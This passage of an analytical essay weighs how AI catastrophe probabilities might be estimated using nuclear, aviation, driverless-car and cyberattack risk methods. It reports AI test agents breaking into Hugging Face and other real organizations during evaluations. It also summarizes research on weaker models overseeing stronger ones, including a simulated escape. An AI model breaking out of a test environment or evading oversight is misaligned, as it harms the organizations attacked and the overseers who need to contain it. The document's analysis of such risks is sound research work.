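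*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes the strongest objection to such figures, that no past events resemble an existential catastrophe from AI closely enough to supply a frequency. Earlier accidents that killed many people, for example, are no guide to the chance of losing control of a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than people). The objection is right about estimates by analogy, but it would also have applied to core melts in 1975. Rasmussen's team got around it by breaking the accident down into failures of pumps, valves and power lines, for which there were records. An estimate for AI would also need to be built from smaller failures that have a record.

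People also multiply these probabilities by the world's population. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes the case for an institute where mathematicians would work on AI safety. He writes that if they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This is a tenth of a percentage point times about 8 billion people. If the 0.1 per cent were instead a relative cut in a 10 per cent risk, the expected number would be only about 800,000. Both figures assume a reduction that nobody could ever measure, and both are averages, which mean little for an event that could happen only once. Gowers says he doesn't know how worried he ought to be, and joined the institute's advisory panel partly for that reason.

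### Limits from other industries

A more careful way to use nuclear and aviation practice is to require AI companies to meet the risk limits from those industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains how this could work for the most capable general-purpose systems. A risk threshold is the highest probability allowed for a given harm. Regulators can draw it as a line on a graph of frequency against deaths, like those in the Executive Summary, and require a system's estimated curve to stay below it. Most AI companies instead use "capability thresholds", which are abilities that trigger extra safeguards, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon.

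Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, cite limits for aircraft and reactors to argue that AI needs numerical standards too. *Affirmative safety* (2024) cites the NRC's safety goals for the same purpose. The limits in these papers, with Russell's, are:

| Limit | What it applies to | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 per hour | Deaths in US aviation | Engels and colleagues |
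| 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour | Aircraft failures that prevent safe flight and landing | Koessler and colleagues |
| 1 in 10,000 per year | Core damage at a US reactor | Engels and colleagues |
| 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | Death of a member of the public, UK nuclear ("unacceptable" above this) | Koessler and colleagues |
| 1 in 1 million per plant-year | The same ("broadly acceptable" below this) | Koessler and colleagues |
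| 0.1 per cent of certain other risks | Death from a US reactor accident | *Affirmative safety* |
| 1 in 10 million per year | Failure of a European nuclear plant | Russell, in Mint |

The two aviation limits are 10,000 times apart because the stricter one is a design rule for particular kinds of failure, while the looser one is a rate of deaths in operation and is probably a target for small private aircraft. An AI company that promised to be "as safe as aviation" could mean either.

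Most of these limits are set per unit of exposure, such as a flight-hour or a plant-year, but AI has no agreed unit. A company could state its risk per year, per model released or per million users, and the choice would greatly change how risky the same system appears. If a limit of one in a million applied to each release, a company with ten releases a year would be allowed ten times the yearly risk of a company with one.

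The NRC's limit of 0.1 per cent of certain other risks is also a comparison with familiar hazards. The NRC adopted it in 1983, four years after withdrawing its endorsement of the Executive Summary. The summary put the average American's risk of dying in any accident at 1 in 1,600 a year, and 0.1 per cent of that is about one in 1.6 million. Everyone would die in an extinction, so each person's risk of dying in one equals its probability, and the same rule would limit the risk of extinction from AI to one in 1.6 million a year. A 10 per cent risk spread evenly over 30 years would be more than 5,000 times that limit. The calculation is useful because it uses a standard that a country has applied to a technology, but it doesn't make the 10 per cent figure any more reliable.

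AI companies' documents usually don't give a probability for the harms they describe. Elon Musk's xAI applies heightened safeguards to requests that pose a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores this at 0 per cent for a fully quantitative risk tolerance, because "non-trivial" is not a number. On a frequency-consequence graph, xAI's rule would give a position on the horizontal axis, at the same 100 deaths as in the Executive Summary's table, but none on the vertical axis.

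Many organizations now state only the "marginal" risk, meaning how much a system adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticizes the inconsistent use of this idea. The choice of baseline can hide a large increase. If each of ten successive models adds 10 per cent to the risk from the one before, each increase looks small, but the risk ends up 2.6 times as high as it started.

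Koessler and colleagues don't think anyone should apply a borrowed limit mechanically, because estimates of AI risk are still "highly unreliable". They want companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They note that American nuclear regulators use their safety goals similarly, to judge whether plants in general need new requirements. This is close to the NRC's 1979 position, which let its staff use accident probabilities but not as the main basis for a decision.

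### The Compton constant

Engels and colleagues, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that includes Max Tegmark, have proposed a measure called the Compton constant, the probability that a superintelligent AI escapes human control. It is named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who is said to have approved the first nuclear test in 1945 after estimating a tiny probability that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

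The historical estimate of the chance that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere is unreliable, and three published versions of it differ by up to a factor of 90. Engels and colleagues give it as less than 3 in 100,000 and call the story apocryphal. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* traces it to a 1959 interview by the writer Pearl Buck, who reported odds "slightly less" than one in three million. The physicist H. C. Dudley later quoted Buck's figure as three in a million, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the bomb, denied that any such probability had ever existed, saying "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." The physicists' calculations could still have been wrong, but nobody seems to have estimated the chance of that.

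For AI, the group had language models play four games in which a weaker model tried to monitor or catch a stronger one. They used the results to estimate how often a chain of models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one, would keep control. When the strongest model was 400 points ahead on a standard rating scale, the estimated success rate ranged from 9.4 per cent in a simulated escape to 51.7 per cent in a debate.

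The same questions that apply to the 1975 graphs apply to this estimate:

- **Counted or modelled?** Both. The group counted wins and losses between pairs of models, then used a formula to extrapolate to chains of oversight. All the games were simulations, and the authors instructed the models to act as adversaries.
- **What do the bounds mean?** They are the results for the easiest and hardest of four games, not the upper and lower limits of one estimate. A fifth game could fall outside them. In the debate game, a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, so 51.7 per cent shows almost no skill.
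- **What does it leave out?** It has no deaths, no dates and no other safeguards. It also leaves out the chance that a real system would try to escape at all.
- **Does the summary keep the caveats?** The authors list the limitations, including possible dependence between steps, and write that their framework could estimate the Compton constant once someone tests it in more realistic settings. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reported that Tegmark had found a 90 per cent likelihood that a highly advanced AI could threaten humanity. That number matches the two hardest games.
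- **Can experience test it?** Partly. Other researchers can repeat the games with newer models, but no one can observe how often superintelligent systems escape.

A high number can lose its caveats as easily as the low ones in the 1975 summary did. It is tempting to put 90 per cent beside a recorded hazard, such as the hurricane that kills 1,000 Americans about once in 25 years. That would require a frequency, which means multiplying four numbers:

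frequency = (systems deployed per year) × (share that try to escape) × (share of attempts that succeed) × (share of escapes that kill 1,000 or more)

The games provide evidence only about the third factor. If one such system appeared each year and the second and fourth factors could each be anything from 1 to 100 per cent, the frequency would lie between once in about 21,000 years and once in 13 months. The hurricane's frequency falls inside that range, so the comparison cannot show which event is more likely. A defensible and useful warning for engineers would leave out the hurricane and say that, in simulations, a chain of weaker models usually failed to control a much stronger one, and that nobody should rely on this kind of oversight alone.

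The group also suggested a "control half-life", the time after which control has probably been lost. If oversight undergoes the same test at regular intervals and fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of still being in control after *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls below one half at the first test if *p* = 0.9, and at the 69th if *p* = 0.01. It depends on the number of tests as well as the risk in each, but the formula assumes that *p* stays constant even as the systems and safeguards change.

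### Driverless cars

Comparisons of driverless cars with human drivers are much sounder, because crash data exist for both. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They compared the taxis' crashes per mile with a rate for human drivers in the same areas, which they calculated from crash records and estimated mileage and adjusted for crashes not reported to the police. The taxis had about 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries per mile. Such crashes were few, so the 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 39 to 99 per cent.

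The comparison counts the same kind of event per mile, on similar roads, for Waymo's cars and for human drivers. The adjustment for unreported crashes uses a small model that other researchers can check. The weaknesses are also easier to discuss than those in estimates of extinction. Waymo's own staff did the work, the human average includes drunk drivers, and some of the miles were driven with older software.

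The evidence is thinner for deaths. About 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have had about 0.7 deaths in the distance Waymo covered. A driverless fleet with no deaths would need about 250 million miles before the upper bound on its death rate, 3/T, fell below the human rate. A large taxi fleet can drive that far in a few years, whereas testing the reactor estimate for accidents with 100 early deaths would take about 70,000 years. No similar calculation is possible for an AI catastrophe, because nobody knows what unit of exposure to use in place of miles.

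### Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Risk models for cyberattacks are the closest AI equivalent to the Reactor Safety Study. SaferAI, a French non-profit, has published a method that divides a particular kind of attack into steps. Its analysts estimate how often attacks occur, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage, first without AI and then with it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to several kinds of attack.

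The baseline, the expected damage without AI, comes partly from historical data. Human experts, and language models prompted to act as experts, then use a system's score on two hacking tests to judge how it would change each step of an attack. A computer samples repeatedly from the ranges of these judgments to get a range for the expected yearly damage. Both estimates use the same definition of harm because they cover one hazard, with and without AI. But the baseline will get harder to measure as attackers adopt AI, because fewer attacks will happen without it.

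Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, review this work and others after a workshop with 22 experts. They warn that most current models assume that their parameters are independent, which is "rarely justified", since an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack has five steps and a system has a 50 per cent chance of being able to do each. If the steps are independent, the chance that it can do all five is about 3 per cent. If all five depend on one underlying skill, the chance is 50 per cent, or 16 times as high. This is the common cause problem again, but shared skills seem likely to be the norm in AI systems, whereas most reactor pump failures have separate causes.

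Jackson and colleagues also note that a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs of parameters that might be related, and that estimating these relations may add more uncertainty than it removes. They therefore favour using several simple models, so that analysts can see how much the answers differ. The Lewis group gave similar advice.

The workshop participants thought many current methods give only a lower bound on total risk, because analysts can model only a few of the possible scenarios. The Reactor Safety Study team had the same problem with its list of accident sequences, but it could at least inspect a finished plant for missing ones.

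### What carries over from reactors

Some AI researchers have used the Reactor Safety Study directly, and Jackson and colleagues name it as a particular inspiration. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites a history of the method written as a tribute to Rasmussen. Jackson and colleagues' account of the study omits the Lewis group's review and the NRC's withdrawal of support, and moves directly to the method's later use in aerospace and chemical plants. They still reach several of the Lewis group's conclusions, including that too much detail can give "a false sense of accuracy".

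Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two writers on AI risk, had earlier cited the study in a draft paper as an example of successful prediction, because it had anticipated details of the Three Mile Island accident. *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, a check of that claim, found that the case had little relevance to whether people can know what to do about AI. WASH-1400 made many small predictions specific to reactors, so a reader could pick out the ones that came true. The final version of the paper omitted the passage.

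*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers who look to nuclear safety for lessons on domestic AI regulation are "quite optimistic" that they can adapt its proven methods. There are reasons to be less optimistic. Rasmussen's team had a fixed design whose parts did known jobs, and failure rates for thousands of ordinary components. A trained AI system has no separate components with known failure rates, and its operators often cannot tell why it gave a particular answer.

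AI systems also change much faster than reactors. Rasmussen's team declined to apply its accident rate to the reactors of 2000, 25 years ahead. A new AI model can make a risk estimate obsolete within months, and attackers and defenders change their tactics too. Jackson and colleagues suggest updating the risk models often or simulating how each side responds, but they worry that the field lacks the resources to keep up.

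Misuse is an even larger difference. The Reactor Safety Study left sabotage out of its calculation, but much of the current work on AI risk is about people who deliberately use AI to attack computer networks or make weapons. The study's method therefore helps least with one of the main risks that AI researchers want to estimate. Unlike faulty equipment, attackers look for another way to cause harm when one is blocked.

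*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early risk models must rely heavily on expert judgment because they lack precedents, and points out that the NRC uses such judgment successfully. But the NRC's experts could draw on experiments, component tests and thousands of reactor-years. According to Jackson and colleagues, experts struggle to give informed judgments without data to calibrate against. Replacing experts with language models is cheaper, but the estimate then comes from the same kind of system whose risk is being assessed.

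### Test agents as precursors

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The same month, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests. These cases resemble the near misses that analysts used to estimate the rate of core damage, but they are not yet enough to estimate a rate for AI. The nuclear analysts had thousands of reports from a known number of reactor-years. For AI, nobody has published a comparable count of test runs, companies largely decide what to disclose, and there is no accepted way to estimate how often such a break-in would lead to deaths. The 700 agents should count as one event,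 like the three reactors at Fukushima, because they shared a cause. The cases are still good evidence about which safeguards fail, and they show that test environments do not reliably contain such agents.

### The case for making comparisons

Decisions about how much AI risk to accept are necessary even without comparisons to other hazards. As Koessler and colleagues point out, a company that releases a powerful model accepts some level of risk whether or not it states a number. A common unit, such as expected deaths, would let companies and governments see whether they are spending too much on one danger and too little on another. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

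Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a risk limit gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. The AEC's hopes for the Reactor Safety Study show that this worry isn't hypothetical. Independent reviewers with access to the calculations would reduce the problem, but only if they had more time than the reviewers of the 1974 draft. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate body to set limits. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that, without limits accepted by society, AI developers have been able to use the language of safety for thresholds that nobody can verify.

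*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for a public process to choose acceptable failure rates for high-risk uses of AI, such as emergency response and urgent medical decisions. It warns that there is no accident record from which to derive these rates. But experience with these uses could accumulate quickly, as it has with driverless cars, and a regulator could then test the claimed rate, which would never be possible for a limit on the probability of extinction.

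NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* reports an interview in which Russell compared AI with aircraft and medicines, which companies cannot sell until they have met safety requirements. The comparison is useful without an estimate of the probability of extinction because it concerns how the products are regulated rather than how dangerous they are. It doesn't specify what evidence an AI company would have to produce.

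Comparing the size of possible disasters can also help with planning. In Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Russell discusses an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. He estimates that Chernobyl caused about 4,000 deaths and cost a trillion dollars, compared with 20 million deaths and 16 trillion dollars for COVID. His death toll for Chernobyl evidently includes the delayed cancer deaths that the 1975 graphs left out. Neither he nor Gilman gives a frequency, so the comparison supports preparing for a failed power grid or an engineered disease but does not show how likely either is.

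Building a risk model can be worthwhile even if its final estimate is poor. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data* gives the example of an attacker who must navigate a large codebase and is very unlikely to succeed without AI. If that step is the bottleneck, evaluators know which skill to test first. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes bands of likelihood and severity with written assumptions, which implies less precision than a single probability and lets critics challenge each step.

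Jackson and colleagues add that two models can disagree about the yearly damage and still agree on which of three safeguards would prevent the most harm. A regulator could act on that agreement without knowing the absolute risk. The Lewis group likewise trusted the Reactor Safety Study most when it was used for ranking.
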